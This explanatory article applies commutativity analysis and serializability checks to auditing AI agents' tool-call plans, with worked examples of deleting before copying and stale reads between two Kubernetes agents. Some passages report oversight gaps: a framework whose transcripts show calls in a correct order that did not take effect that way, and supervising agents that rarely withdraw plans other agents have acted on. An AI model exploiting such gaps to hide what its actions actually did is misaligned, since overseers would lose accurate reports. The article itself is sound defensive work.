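# Commutativity analysis for auditing the plans of AI agents

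## When does the order of an agent's actions matter?

Commutativity analysis is a family of methods for finding which operations can run in any order without changing the result. Adding 3 to a number and adding 5 to it commute, because either order gives the same sum. Adding 3 and doubling do not commute, because 10 becomes 26 if the addition comes first and 23 if the doubling does. Designers of databases, compilers and distributed systems have used this property for decades to decide which operations can run at the same time and which must wait. Order now matters for AI agents too, because they copy files, delete accounts, pay invoices and change permissions, and some of those actions do harm only in the wrong order.

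An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool call is one request to read or change something outside the model, such as listing a folder or issuing a refund. The state is everything that tool calls can read or change. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that once an agent has read a value, the value stays in its context (the text the model works from) as a fixed premise, even if the state has since changed. A plan is the set of tool calls an agent intends to make, together with any order it puts on them. The order is often partial, meaning that the plan requires a few calls to come before others and leaves the remaining pairs unordered.

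The ideas are much older than language models. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces locks, which make other operations wait, to Eswaran and colleagues in 1976. It traces serializability, the usual standard for a correct concurrent run, to Papadimitriou in 1979, and optimistic control, which runs operations first and checks for clashes afterwards, to Kung and Robinson in 1981. Rinard and Diniz introduced commutativity analysis for compilers in 1996. In 2011, Shapiro and colleagues defined conflict-free replicated data types, whose updates merge to the same state in any order.

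### What "commute" means exactly

Pick a starting state, run call A and then call B, and note the final state and what each call returned. Go back to the same starting state and run B and then A. The two calls commute if, from every starting state, both runs end in the same state and each call returns the same value in both. Koskinen and Bansal (2020), in *Reducing Commutativity Verification to Reachability with Differencing Abstractions*, give the definition in essentially this form:

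A and B commute if, for every state σ, σ_AB ≃ σ_BA and the return values agree,

where σ_AB is the state that A followed by B produces from σ, and ≃ means "equivalent".

The condition on return values is easy to overlook. *Automatic Generation of Precise and Useful Commutativity Conditions (Extended Version)* (Bansal, Koskinen and Tripp, 2018) illustrates it with a set S and two operations: add(y) puts y into S, and contains(x) reports whether x is in S. If S starts empty and x and y are the same element, S ends up holding that element in either order. But contains returns "false" if it runs first and "true" if it runs second, so the calls do not commute. They do commute if x and y differ, or if the element was already in S. The condition for commuting is therefore x ≠ y ∨ (x = y ∧ x ∈ S), where S is the set before either call. Commuting only in some starting states or for some arguments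 is called conditional commutativity, and it is very common among real tools.

An agent chooses its next step based on what the last call returned, so different return values can change every later step. Two calls that each add money to a balance commute if the tool replies "done", but strictly speaking they do not if it replies with the new balance. Even then, an agent that ignores the reply would act the same way whichever call ran first.

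Koskinen and Bansal count two states as equivalent when no later sequence of calls could return different values on them. In their example, a set stored in two slots is the same whether 5 is in the first slot and 3 in the second or the other way around. For agents, someone has to decide which parts of the state to compare. If the comparison includes the timestamps in an access log, almost no two calls commute and the analysis is not useful.

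### Six calls that close an account

Suppose a company asks an agent to close a contractor's account. The agent plans six calls:

1. Copy the contractor's files into folder F.
2. Delete the account and its files.
3. Remove a salary sheet that is already in F.
4. Share F with a client.
5. Add 200 to the contractor's final payment, which stands at 1,000.
6. Withhold 10% of the payment.

Six calls can run in 720 orders, but they form only 15 pairs, and checking the pairs is often enough. *Limits of Commutativity on Abstract Data Types* (2010) gives the theorem that if every pair of operations in a collection commutes, the collection leaves the same final state in any order. This is because swapping neighbouring operations can turn any order into any other, and no such swap changes the final state. Most pairs here commute. For example, deleting the account does not affect the payment, assuming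 that payroll keeps its own records. Calls 1 and 3 commute provided that none of the contractor's files has the same name as the salary sheet. If one does, the removal could hit the wrong file.

Calls 1 and 2 do not commute, because their order changes both the final state and the return values. If the agent copies the files first, F holds them by the time the account is deleted. If it deletes the account first, the copy call returns an error because the files no longer exist, and they are lost unless there is a backup.

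Calls 5 and 6 do not commute either. Adding first gives (1,000 + 200) × 0.9 = 1,080, while withholding first gives 1,000 × 0.9 + 200 = 1,100. For any payment x, addition a and withholding rate r, the two results are (x + a)(1 − r) and x(1 − r) + a, which differ by a × r. Here the difference is 20 whatever the initial payment, and it would be zero only if the addition or the rate were zero.

The two calls in this second pair are enough to show that their order matters, but whether a given order is wrong depends on what the company wants. If the 10% is meant to cover the extra 200, then 1,080 is right, and if the 200 repays expenses free of withholding, then 1,100 is. Because many tasks have several acceptable orders, *Prefix Executability* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that use tools, replays an agent's calls instead of comparing them with a single reference sequence. It checks at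 each step whether the call can run: whether the tool is available, the arguments are well formed, the preconditions hold and any value from an earlier call is present. That test would catch deletion before copying, because the copy fails, but it would accept both payment orders, because every call in them can run.

A related test looks at whether one call needs something from another. *ParaAgent* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to sort pairs of tools into four kinds: the later tool needs a value that only the earlier one outputs, the later tool needs something the earlier one created or changed, the two merely tend to appear in that order, or they are independent. Calls 1 and 2 fit this scheme badly. Deleting an account needs nothing from the copy, so under the prompt's definitions copying first is at most a custom. But the copy has to come first because of what the deletion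 destroys. A test based on needs can miss that, while commutativity covers both needs and destructive effects.

An order-sensitive hazard is a harm that occurs under some orders of a plan's calls but not others. The lost files are an example. Sharing F with the wrong client is also a harm, but it occurs in all 720 orders, so comparing orders will not reveal it.

### What an onlooker sees between two calls

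Calls 3 and 4 commute under the definition. In either order, the salary sheet is gone at the end, the client has access to F, and both tools report success. But if the agent shares the folder first, the client can open the sheet until it is removed. A client who downloads it before then keeps a copy, and the definition does not count this difference because the compared state excludes the client's laptop.

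Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *PNUTS* (Cooper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2008), which describes a Yahoo database, gives the example of a user who removes his mother from the list of people who can view his photos and then posts pictures from spring break. The database keeps several copies of each record, and under a weak consistency rule one copy may apply the two updates in the opposite order. All copies eventually agree, but for some time a reader of that copy sees a state that "never should have existed". *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in Google's permission system. Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. If the permission check ignores the order of those changes, Bob can read the documents. The paper calls this the "new enemy" problem, and the system gives every permission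 change a time stamp to prevent it.

One way to show the hazard is to count the onlooker's action, here the client's attempt to open the sheet, as a third operation. The three operations can happen in six orders, and the client gets the sheet in only one of them: share, open, remove. In the other five, the client is refused access or finds the file missing. The result of the attempt depends on the order, so the three operations do not all commute. Requiring the removal before the sharing leaves three orders, all harmless.

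Final-state equivalence compares only the end points. Observable equivalence is stricter, counting two orders as equal only if nobody who can look, at any point, could tell them apart. *A Revised and Verified Proof of the Scalable Commutativity Rule* (2018) has a partial version, in which a reordering is harmless if no *future* operation can distinguish it from the original. This is still too weak for the salary sheet if the client's attempt comes after both calls, when the two orders can no longer be distinguished. The analysis has to include the attempt among the operations that may fall between the calls.

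However, almost any two changes will fail the full version if someone might see the state between them. This includes many pairs that nobody minds, such as the contractor's files arriving in F shortly before or shortly after the client gets access. A checker that uses the full version therefore needs an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state, to define which intermediate states are bad. Here the invariant might be "no client can open a salary sheet".

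### Where the order becomes uncertain

If the withholding is meant to cover the extra 200, a sensible plan must put 1 before 2, 3 before 4, and 5 before 6. Any of the 90 orders that do this, out of 720, is acceptable. But these requirements protect the company only if the calls take effect in the planned order, and an agent's calls may not do so for several reasons.

The most direct case is parallel dispatch. *W&D* (2026) describes how leading models increasingly issue several tool calls in one step, which then run concurrently, reducing both waiting time and the number of steps. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Parallel tool use*, Claude models may do this by default, and the interface leaves the execution order to the developer. Anthropic advises that independent, read-only calls are usually safe to run together, while tools with side effects or shared state may be better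 run one at a time. To reduce dependent calls in a batch, Anthropic suggests giving the model the instruction "Only batch tool calls that are independent of each other." This in effect asks the model to judge for itself whether the calls commute.

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when dependent calls end up in one batch. The test used LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, whose standard tool runner starts all the calls of a turn at once. The task had five steps that depend on one another, beginning with creating a database and ending with sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o mini batched calls in all 30 of its turns, and in 22 of them the effects landed out of order. Llama 3.2 batched calls in 3 of 30 turns, and the effects landed out of order in 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued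 one call at a time, and its effects always landed in order. Effects landed out of order only when the tools had unequal delays, because the fastest tool finished first. In some runs, traffic went to a database that did not exist yet.

Khan simulated the delays and tested three small models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the counts demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it happens in practice. More troubling, whatever the rates, is that the framework returned results in the order of the original calls in all 33 batched turns, so a developer reading the transcript would see a correct sequence. In the contractor's case, copying a large folder takes longer than deleting an account, so the same tool runner could destroy files midway through the copy while the transcript showed the copy first.

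Khan defines the anomaly as any difference between the order in which an agent issued its writes and the order in which they took effect. This definition is broad. In the smallest example that satisfies it, the two writes go to different places, so the final state is the same in either order. Commutativity distinguishes reorderings like that one from the case of the missing database.

Adding a second agent makes the order of actions uncertain even if each agent runs its own calls strictly in sequence. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live cluster running Kubernetes, a system for running software services across many machines. A faulty update had left several services on a bad software image, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to set up a "canary", a trial copy of one of those services that would later take a small share of live traffic, with the same image as the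 original. A listed the services before the canary existed. B read the original's image, still the bad one, at 4.5 seconds and created the canary at 6.1. A repaired the services on its list at 8.2. Both agents reported success, but the canary kept the bad image. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the good image. A serializability check compares the actual result with the results of such one-at-a-time runs. A had acted on a stale read, a value that someone else changed after the agent read it and before it acted, because its list of services went out of date when B created the canary. The same problem can arise whenever an agent pauses to think. Yang and colleagues observe that a model's reasoning takes seconds to minutes while a tool acts in milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time for someone else to change what the agent has read.

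Retries are less conspicuous. A call that times out may have done its work and lost only the reply, but most agent systems assume that a call either succeeds or fails. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) attributes duplicate actions and corrupted state to naive retrying. The damage from a repeat depends on the call. Lyu and colleagues distinguish a blind write, which sets a value regardless of what was there, from a read-modify-write, whose effect builds on the earlier value. Of the two, only a blind write is harmless to repeat, at least if nobody has changed the value in the meantime. Call 5 is a read-modify-write. Suppose it goes through but times out, the agent moves on to call 6, and then it tries call 5 again. The payment goes from 1,000 to 1,200, then to 1,080, then to 1,280, which neither order of the two planned calls could produce.

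Agents also revise their plans as they work. An agent that shares F, then lists its contents and finds the salary sheet, will remove the sheet at once. It will then have carried out call 4 before call 3, the order a careful plan would forbid. With several agents, the correction may arrive too late. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent broadcasts a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third has already begun on the original. Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models, in which a supervising agent could withdraw a plan after another agent had acted on it. The supervisors withdrew none of the plans with one model, 15.5% with another and 44.5% with the third. In all 120 sessions where the plan was withdrawn, a system with no safeguard kept work that relied on it. The design made this almost inevitable, since the acting agent always read the plan first. The difference between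 models is more informative, because it means that the choice of model alone can determine how often supervisors withdraw plans that other agents have already acted on.

The last source lies outside the agents. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies to agents an old notion from computer security, the gap between time of check and time of use. An agent reads something, assumes it will stay as it was, and acts on it after an attacker or an unrelated process has changed it. In Khan's constructed example, which involves no attacker, a booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June, the user moves the trip to the 21st while the agent is drafting the reservation, and the agent books the 14th. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) finds the same gap inside a single step of a browser agent, where the page can change after the agent picks a button but before it clicks. In the contractor's case, a colleague might add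 a new salary sheet to F just after the agent has removed the old one. The agent then shares the folder, and the client can read the new sheet even though all six calls were in the right order.

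## How can one tell whether two operations commute?

When the order of calls is uncertain, a checker must determine which pairs give the same result in either order. Trying both orders on the real system is rarely possible, since one of the calls may delete an account, and a trial would cover only one starting state. The classical methods instead analyze the operations' code or a description of what they do. The crudest method compares the data that two operations access. Finer methods recognize more commuting pairs, but they need more information and computation.

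### Comparing footprints

Bernstein (1966), in *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing*, described conditions under which two successive parts of a program can run in parallel and still produce the same results. The conditions compare footprints. Write R(A) for the set of things that operation A reads and W(A) for the set it writes. Temple University's *CIS 307*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a block that computes x := u + v and then y := x × w. The block reads u, v, x and w, and it writes x and y. Operations A and B satisfy Bernstein's conditions if

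R(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅, W(A) ∩ R(B) = ∅ and W(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅.

Two operations commute if they do not conflict, meaning that neither writes anything the other reads or writes. Each then reads the same inputs whether it runs first or second, and neither overwrites the other's results.

The conditions are sufficient for commutativity but not necessary. Two deposits into one account both read and write the balance, so they violate all three conditions, yet the total is the same in either order. Two calls that set a ticket's status to "closed" also conflict but commute. The University of Utah's *CS4230 L6notes*, lecture notes on parallel programming, describe a large class of such cases called reductions, which repeatedly update a result in the pattern "result = result op value". The notes allow reordering if op is associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms does not matter, but op must also be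 commutative. For example, joining text is associative, but joining "a" and "b" gives "ab" or "ba" depending on the order.

### Running both orders on symbols

Compilers in the 1990s ran parts of a program in parallel only if the parts were independent in Bernstein's sense. This ruled out many scientific programs because they add contributions from many sources into shared totals. Rinard and Diniz built a compiler that could recognize that such updates commute (*Commutativity Analysis*, 1997).

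Their introductory example is a graph in which every node keeps a running sum. The operation visit(p) adds p to a node's sum. If nobody has visited the node before, it also marks the node and calls visit on up to two neighbours, passing them the node's own stored value. Suppose that visit(p₁) and visit(p₂) reach the same node. The compiler tests them as follows:

1. It compares footprints. Independent operations commute, so it could stop here if the test succeeded, but both calls write the sum.
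2. It executes the two calls in both orders, using symbols instead of numbers. One order gives (sum + p₁) + p₂ and the other gives (sum + p₂) + p₁.
3. It simplifies the expressions. Here it turns the nested additions into one long addition and sorts the terms, so that both become sum + p₁ + p₂.
4. It compares the results for every variable. The sums match, and the mark is set in both orders.
5. It compares the operations that the two calls start. Whichever call comes first visits the neighbours, and it passes them the node's stored value, which doesn't depend on p₁ or p₂. The calls to the neighbours are therefore the same in both orders.

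The last step replaces the comparison of return values in the definition of commuting. The operations that this compiler tests return nothing, but they can start further operations, and a difference in those could change everything that follows. The contractor's extra pay and withholding fail the same test at step 4, because (x + a)(1 − r) and x(1 − r) + a do not simplify to the same expression.

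The compiler tests every pair of operations that a computation might call, and it generates parallel code only if all the pairs pass. It also puts a lock around each update, because operations that commute can run in either order but can still interfere if they overlap. Without the lock, two deposits of 30 and 50 could both read a balance of 100, and one would write 130 and the other 150, losing one of the deposits.

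Rinard and Diniz tried the compiler on three complete programs. On 16 processors, Barnes-Hut, which simulates bodies that attract one another, ran 11 to 12 times as fast as the serial version. Water, which simulates liquid water, ran a little over 8 times as fast. String, which maps the rock between two oil wells, ran almost 13 times as fast on a realistic data set but only about 4.5 times as fast on a small test set, where about a fifth of the work remained serial. Versions that programmers had parallelized by hand were faster still on 16 processors, by 25% to 37% for Barnes-Hut. The exception was String on the small test set, where the hand-parallelized version was slower. In the main force calculation of Barnes-Hut, 17 of the 21 pairs of operations passed the footprint test and only 4 needed symbolic execution. Analysing the whole program took about 0.65 seconds.

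An earlier report by Rinard and Diniz (1996) proves that the basic analysis is sound, but the proof and the results apply only to a restricted kind of program. The researchers had translated and partly reorganized the three programs to suit the compiler. They also left out any computation that performs input or output, since running it in parallel could change the order of the outputs. Almost every tool call is input or output from the agent's point of view, so the method can work on tool calls only if someone supplies a model of what each tool does.

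### A bank account in full

The compiler looks for pairs that commute whatever the state. Many pairs commute only in some states, and a bank account is the standard illustration. Weihl (1988), in *Commutativity-Based Concurrency Control for Abstract Data Types*, uses an account with three operations. A deposit adds a positive amount and always succeeds. A withdrawal returns OK if the balance covers it, and otherwise returns NO and changes nothing. A third operation reads the balance. If b is the balance before either operation runs, then working through both orders gives these conditions:

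| Pair | The two commute exactly when |
|---|---|
| deposit d₁, deposit d₂ | always |
| deposit d, withdraw w | b ≥ w, or b + d < w |
| withdraw w₁, withdraw w₂ | b ≥ w₁ + w₂, or b < max(w₁, w₂) |
| deposit d, read balance | never |
| withdraw w, read balance | b < w |
| read balance, read balance | always |

If an account holds 100, withdrawals of 30 and 40 commute because the balance covers both. Withdrawals of 30 and 120 also commute, since the bank refuses the larger one in either order. Two withdrawals of 60 do not commute, because only the first one succeeds. The account ends at 40 either way, so a test that compared only final balances would miss the difference. If the two withdrawals pay different suppliers, the order determines which supplier gets the money.

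If an account holds 20, a deposit of 50 and a withdrawal of 60 do not commute. If the deposit comes first, the balance rises to 70, the withdrawal succeeds and 10 is left. If the withdrawal comes first, the bank refuses it and the account ends at 70. The order matters only when the withdrawal would fail before the deposit but succeed after it. The two operations therefore commute at a balance of 60 or more, where the withdrawal succeeds in either order, and below 10, where it fails in either order.

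A footprint test would flag every pair in the table except two readings of the balance. The table clears many more pairs, but only for someone who knows the balance, and the balance an agent last read may be out of date.

### What the replies reveal

A system that sees the replies can often tell whether two withdrawals commute without knowing the account balance. Weihl treats a successful withdrawal and a refused one as different operations, because the reply gives information about the account's state. He considers a database that runs transactions, which are groups of operations that take effect together or not at all. Two transactions can work on the same account at once as long as their operations commute. If a transaction fails partway, the database has to cancel what it did, and Weihl found that two common ways of cancelling require different definitions of "commute".

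Operations A and B commute *forward* if, from every state in which each could run by itself, they can run in both orders and end in the same state. A deposit and a successful withdrawal commute forward, because a balance that covers the withdrawal still covers it after the deposit. Two successful withdrawals may not, because a balance of 100 covers one withdrawal of 60 but not two.

A and B commute *backward* if, whenever they can run one after the other, they can also run in the opposite order and end in the same state. This reverses the results for the two pairs. If two withdrawals have both succeeded, the balance must have covered their total, so either could have run first. If a withdrawal of 60 succeeded after a deposit of 50, it may have needed that deposit, so it could fail if it ran first.

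The right definition depends on the state in which an operation runs. Some databases keep each transaction's changes on a private list until it finishes, so operations run without the changes made by other unfinished transactions. Forward commutativity is the right test for these databases, because the balance may cover each of two withdrawals alone but not both. Other databases change the shared state at once and keep a log for undoing the changes. Each operation then runs in a state that already includes the effects of unfinished transactions, so backward commutativity is the right test. In a later report, Weihl examines these two approaches in more general form and again finds that they need different notions of commutativity.

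Cancelling can go wrong even when the operations commute under both definitions. Weihl describes a database that undoes a change by restoring the value it saved beforehand. Suppose the balance is 100, transaction A deposits 30, and transaction B then deposits 50. B finishes successfully, and then A fails and restores the 100 it had saved, which erases B's deposit as well as A's. Withdrawing 30 would have cancelled only A's deposit. An agent that rolls back by writing an old value into a record would make the same mistake.

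Sometimes two operations can be swapped safely when they come in one order but not the other. Richard Lipton introduced the idea of movers for this in 1975, and Bansal and colleagues use it in their work on commutativity conditions. A is a *right mover* with respect to B if, whenever A followed by B is possible, B followed by A is also possible and gives the same result. A can then move later, to the right of B on a timeline, and B is a *left mover* with respect to A. In one of their examples, a counter can go up at any time but can go down only if it is above zero. A decrement followed by an increment can always be swapped, because adding 1 first cannot prevent the decrement. An increment followed by a decrement can be swapped only if the counter started above zero.

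On the bank account, a successful withdrawal is a right mover with respect to a deposit, but a deposit is not always a right mover with respect to a successful withdrawal. An agent's scheduler could therefore postpone a payment until after an incoming transfer without changing the result, as long as nobody reads the balance in between. To move the payment ahead of the transfer, the scheduler would have to check that the account already holds enough money. Two operations commute backward when each is a right mover with respect to the other.

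### Proving and finding the conditions

Conditions like those in the table are easy to get wrong by hand, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of operations. In *Verification of Semantic Commutativity Conditions and Inverse Operations on Linked Data Structures*, Kim and Rinard (2011) had developers write the conditions and a computer prove them. One obstacle was that running two operations in different orders can leave different data in memory that mean the same thing, as with the earlier set stored in two slots. For a set stored as a linked list, Rinard and Diniz's compiler would compare the lists and conclude that two insertions do not commute. Kim and Rinard compare the sets instead, relying on a separate proof that the code implements a set correctly.

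For each condition, their system generates two small test programs. One is used to prove that the condition is sound, meaning that both orders give the same result whenever it holds. The other is used to prove that it is complete, meaning that the orders give different results whenever it fails. The Jahob verification system then tries to prove both properties for all states and arguments, not just sampled ones. Kim (2011), in a master's thesis of the same title, reports 765 conditions for two kinds of set, three kinds of map and a simple accumulator. Jahob verified all but 57 of the 1,530 test programs without help. Those 57 all concerned one data structure, a list indexed by whole numbers, and Jahob verified them after the researchers added 201 hints.

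The conditions come in three forms, which a system evaluates before either operation runs, between the two, or after both. The last two forms can use replies in place of facts about the state. For example, when x and y are equal, the condition given earlier for contains(x) and add(y) depends on whether x is already in the set, which the reply from contains shows once it has run.

Bansal and colleagues automated the task that Kim and Rinard left to developers, which is finding the condition in the first place. Their tool, Servois, starts from a description of what must hold before each operation and what the operation changes. It sends questions to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Servois builds up two formulas, one for cases in which the operations always commute and one for cases in which they never do. Both formulas start out empty. For contains(x)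 and add(y) on a set S, the search runs like this:

1. Servois considers all cases together. The solver finds one in which the operations do not commute (x = 0, y = 0, S empty) and one in which they do (x = 0, y = 1, S containing 0). Servois therefore looks for a question that separates the two, and picks "is x equal to y?"
2. If x ≠ y, the solver proves that the operations always commute. Servois adds this region to the "commute" formula.
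3. If x = y, the solver again finds cases of both kinds: the operations commute if S contains 0 and do not if S is empty. Servois picks the question "is x in S?"
4. If x = y and x is in S, the operations always commute. If x = y and x is not in S, they never do. No cases are left, and the search ends.

This took between 0.4 and 3.6 seconds, depending on how Servois chose its questions. The slower strategy looks one step ahead and usually finds a shorter, more readable condition, but it needed 122 solver queries instead of 10. For two removals from a set, the slower strategy needed 192 queries and 6.4 seconds. In the worst case the search grows exponentially with the number of candidate questions, and Servois generated up to 61 for a single pair. The five data structures in the test were small and well understood, so these times are weak evidence of how long the analysis would take for a tool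 with dozens of fields.

If an operation can fail, it has no result in some states, and the question of whether both orders agree takes a logical form that solvers handle poorly. Servois adds an "error" state so that every operation has a result in every state. Two orders then differ if only one ends in the error state, as when an agent deletes files before copying them instead of after.

The test most relevant to agents involved BlockKing, a game that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. A player enters by sending at least 50 units of money. The program stores the player's details in shared variables, requests a random number from an outside service, and uses it to determine whether the player has won. Before the number arrives, a second player can enter, which overwrites the first player's details. The number requested for the first player then counts for the second, who in effect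 gains an extra chance of winning.

In 1.4 seconds, Servois found that two entries fail to commute exactly when the players are different people and both send at least 50, which covers practically every real case. Bansal and colleagues then changed the program to store each player's details separately. After that, entries from different players failed to commute only when both won, in which case the later winner takes the title. Bansal and colleagues considered this acceptable. The tool narrowed the problem to one case and left a person to judge whether it was harmful. An agent that writes to a shared record, waits for a slow tool and then acts on the record has the same weakness as the original program.

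These proofs depend on the description of the operations, and Koskinen and Bansal point out that a description can be true and still mislead. For example, a description of push, which puts an item on top of a stack, might state only that push can always run. That is true, but it omits the new item, so Servois would produce a wrong condition for when push commutes with pop, which removes the top item. Koskinen and Bansal avoid this by checking conditions against the source code, but that isn't possible if an agent's tool is a remote service whose code is secret.

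### Catching a race while the program runs

The methods described so far cover all possible runs. *Commutativity race detection* (Dimitrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2014) analyzes one actual run. It defines a commutativity race as two calls to a software library that can happen at the same time but do not commute. Older race detectors look for unprotected reads and writes of the same memory location. They report nothing when two threads (parts of a program that run side by side) store different values under the same key of a table that locks its own memory correctly. This is still a commutativity race, because the value that remains depends on which thread stores last.

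The detector needs a commutativity specification, which gives the conditions under which pairs of calls commute, and vector clocks, which show which calls could have happened at the same time. Each thread keeps a vector clock, a list with one counter per thread, and raises its own counter as it works. When one thread waits for another, it sets each counter in its list to the higher of the two threads' values. A call with clock (2, 0) came before one with clock (2, 1), because no counter in the first list is higher than in the second. Calls with clocks (2, 0) and (0, 1) have no such order, so either could have come first. If they also don't commute, the detector reports a race.

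Comparing each new call with all earlier ones would make the detector slower as a run went on. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore restricted the language for writing conditions so that each call needs only a constant number of comparisons. For example, two writes to a table can clash only if they use the same key, so a detector can look up that key instead of searching the whole history. Their detector found harmful races in real applications, with overhead comparable to that of the best low-level detectors of the time.

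Vasiladiotis, Castañeda Lozano and colleagues also use a running program, to find loops whose iterations could run in parallel. They test for commutativity instead of data dependence, which lets them handle both regular arrays and irregular linked structures. Evidence from runs can miss clashes. For example, a clash that occurs only at a low balance will not appear in a run where the balance is high. Methods that learn conditions from examples have the same limit. Bansal and colleagues describe one by Gehr and colleagues (2015), which samples concrete arguments and looks for a formula that fits them, but does not guarantee that the formula is sound.

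### Pairs that no method can settle

No algorithm can decide for every pair of operations whether they commute. Suppose operation A puts whole numbers it is given into a fixed polynomial, adds 1 to a counter c if the result is zero, and otherwise does nothing. Operation B doubles the counter. If some input makes the polynomial zero, A and B do not commute for that input, because 2(c + 1) is not equal to 2c + 1. If no input does, A never changes anything and the two always commute. Deciding whether they always commute therefore requires deciding whether the polynomial has a whole-number solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all polynomials.

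Rinard and Diniz face the same problem when they compare expressions, because it is undecidable in general whether two expressions always have the same value. Practical tools handle the common cases and give up on the others. When a sound tool gives up, it must report that the operations may not commute. Rinard and Diniz's compiler treats any operation it cannot analyse as commuting with nothing. In their prototype, that included every operation that creates an object, though many of those would have been harmless.

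Servois applies the same rule to regions of a pair's possible states. It adds a region to the "commute" formula only after the solver has proved that the operations commute there, so a user can stop the search at any time and still have a sound condition. If the user stops immediately, the formula is "never", which is sound for every pair of operations but useless. If the search for two refund calls stops after proving that they commute when they concern different customers, a checker can let refunds to different customers run in any order. It still has to keep two refunds to the same customer in sequence, even if a longer search would have shown that they commute too.

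## What does a serializability check find when several agents share state?

Commutativity tests compare two operations at a time. When several agents each make many calls, requiring every pair to commute would forbid most useful work, because agents often read and change the same records without harming one another. A serializability check is less strict. It lets different agents' calls interleave and tests whether the whole run had the same result as some run in which the agents worked one after another.

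### Taking turns, in some order

*The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates* (Papadimitriou, 1979) calls a run serializable if it has the same effect as letting the users take turns in some order, with each finishing a whole transaction before the next begins. The overlapping deposits in the previous section fail this test because one was lost, whereas both would have counted if the users had taken turns in either order.

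This standard is useful because if every transaction leaves the database consistent when it runs alone, then running them one after another does too, and so does any run with the same effect. Nobody has to examine how the transactions might interleave.

Testing for serializability is harder. Suppose agent B reads a value that agent A wrote, and agent C also writes to the same place. In an equivalent sequence, C must come either before A or after B, since otherwise B would read C's value. A long run can contain many such choices, and they constrain one another. Papadimitriou proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases.

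Practical checkers therefore use a stricter standard, conflict serializability, which removes the choices by keeping every two conflicting operations in the order in which they happened. The checker draws a precedence graph with a node for each agent and an arrow from A to B whenever A has to come first. Lyu and colleagues list three kinds of arrow:

- Write–read: B read a value that A had written.
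- Write–write: B overwrote a value that A had written.
- Read–write: B overwrote a value that A had read.

If the graph has no cycle, the checker can order the agents so that every arrow points forward, and that order is an equivalent sequence of turns. If the graph has a cycle, no such order exists. Finding a cycle is fast even in a large graph. Later theory uses the same arrows for weaker guarantees. *Analysing Snapshot Isolation* credits this approach to Adya's *Weak Consistency* (1999) and describes how each guarantee corresponds to a set of permitted graphs.

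The stricter standard rejects some harmless runs. Suppose A reads a ticket's status, B sets it to "open", A sets it to "closed", and C sets it to "archived". A read the status before B changed it, so there is an arrow from A to B. A then overwrote B's value, so there is also an arrow from B to A. The run is serializable despite this cycle, because running A, B and C one after another would give A the same status to read and leave the ticket archived.

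Other false alarms arise because the graph doesn't record what the operations do. If A makes a deposit, B makes a deposit and A makes another, the arrows between A and B form a cycle, although deposits commute. A checker with a rule that deposits commute can leave out those arrows. Without such rules, there is little room for improvement. According to the 2019 blog post *Discussing "An optimality theory of concurrency control for databases"*, Kung and Papadimitriou proved that serializability is the best achievable standard for a system that has only syntactic information, such as which items each transaction reads and writes.

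### The cycle in the canary case

In the Kubernetes case described earlier, agent A repaired services that ran a bad software image while agent B copied one of those services, bad image included, into a canary release. Four calls are enough to build the graph:

| Time | Call | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services | which services exist | |
| 4.5 s | B checks the original service | its image | |
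| 6.1 s | B creates the canary | | which services exist |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the original service | | its image |

A read the list of services before B added to it, which gives a read–write arrow from A to B. B read the image before A replaced it, which gives another from B to A. The two arrows form a cycle, so the run fails the check. The failure reflects a real error, because the canary would have ended up with the good image if the agents had run one after the other, in either order.

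A changed existing services and B only created a new one, so the agents never wrote to the same thing. Lyu and colleagues point out that a common safeguard in coding tools, giving each agent its own set of files to modify, would therefore not prevent this case. That rule prevents write–write arrows, and this cycle has none.

The arrow from A to B is also easy to miss. The canary did not exist when A listed the services, so a checker that records only the returned items will find no overlap between A's reads and B's writes. It has to record that A read *which services exist*, so that adding a service counts as a change to what A read. Databases have the same problem with "phantoms", records that appear after a search that would have matched them. The SQL standard defines its levels of protection partly by whether they allow phantoms. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, by Berenson,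 Bernstein and colleagues, found the standard's definitions too ambiguous to describe several popular levels correctly.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That is probably too strong, since A's final check listed the new canary. A dismissed it as outside the incident, but a more careful agent might have looked at its image. Still, nothing would have forced an agent to look before the next release, because the canary had no running copies and raised no alarm.

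### Stale generations, phantom tools and cascades

Khan models an agent's work as a series of operations, each with three phases. The agent reads some shared values, generates its next action, and then writes the results all at once. Papadimitriou's transactions have the same shape, with a "possibly lengthy local computation" in the middle. Khan's version also records which tools the agent could see when it read and when it wrote. It defines several anomalies, one of which, the reordering of tool effects within a single operation, concerns a single agent's plan. The other three that Khan's detectors cover can be stated as follows:

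- **Stale generation.** Operation i reads a value, another agent's operation j writes a different value in the same place, and i then writes its own results. In symbols, read time(i) < write time(j) < write time(i).
- **Phantom tool.** An agent plans to use a tool that was available when it read the shared state but has disappeared by the time it writes.
- **Causal cascade.** An operation stands although it relied, directly or through other operations, on work that someone has since withdrawn.

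A run can contain a stale generation and still pass a serializability check. Suppose an agent reads a list of approved clients, a manager removes one client from the list, and the agent then shares a folder with that client. This is a stale generation, but the run is serializable because the result is the same as if the agent had shared the folder before the manager changed the list. The precedence graph has one arrow, from the agent to the manager, and no cycle.

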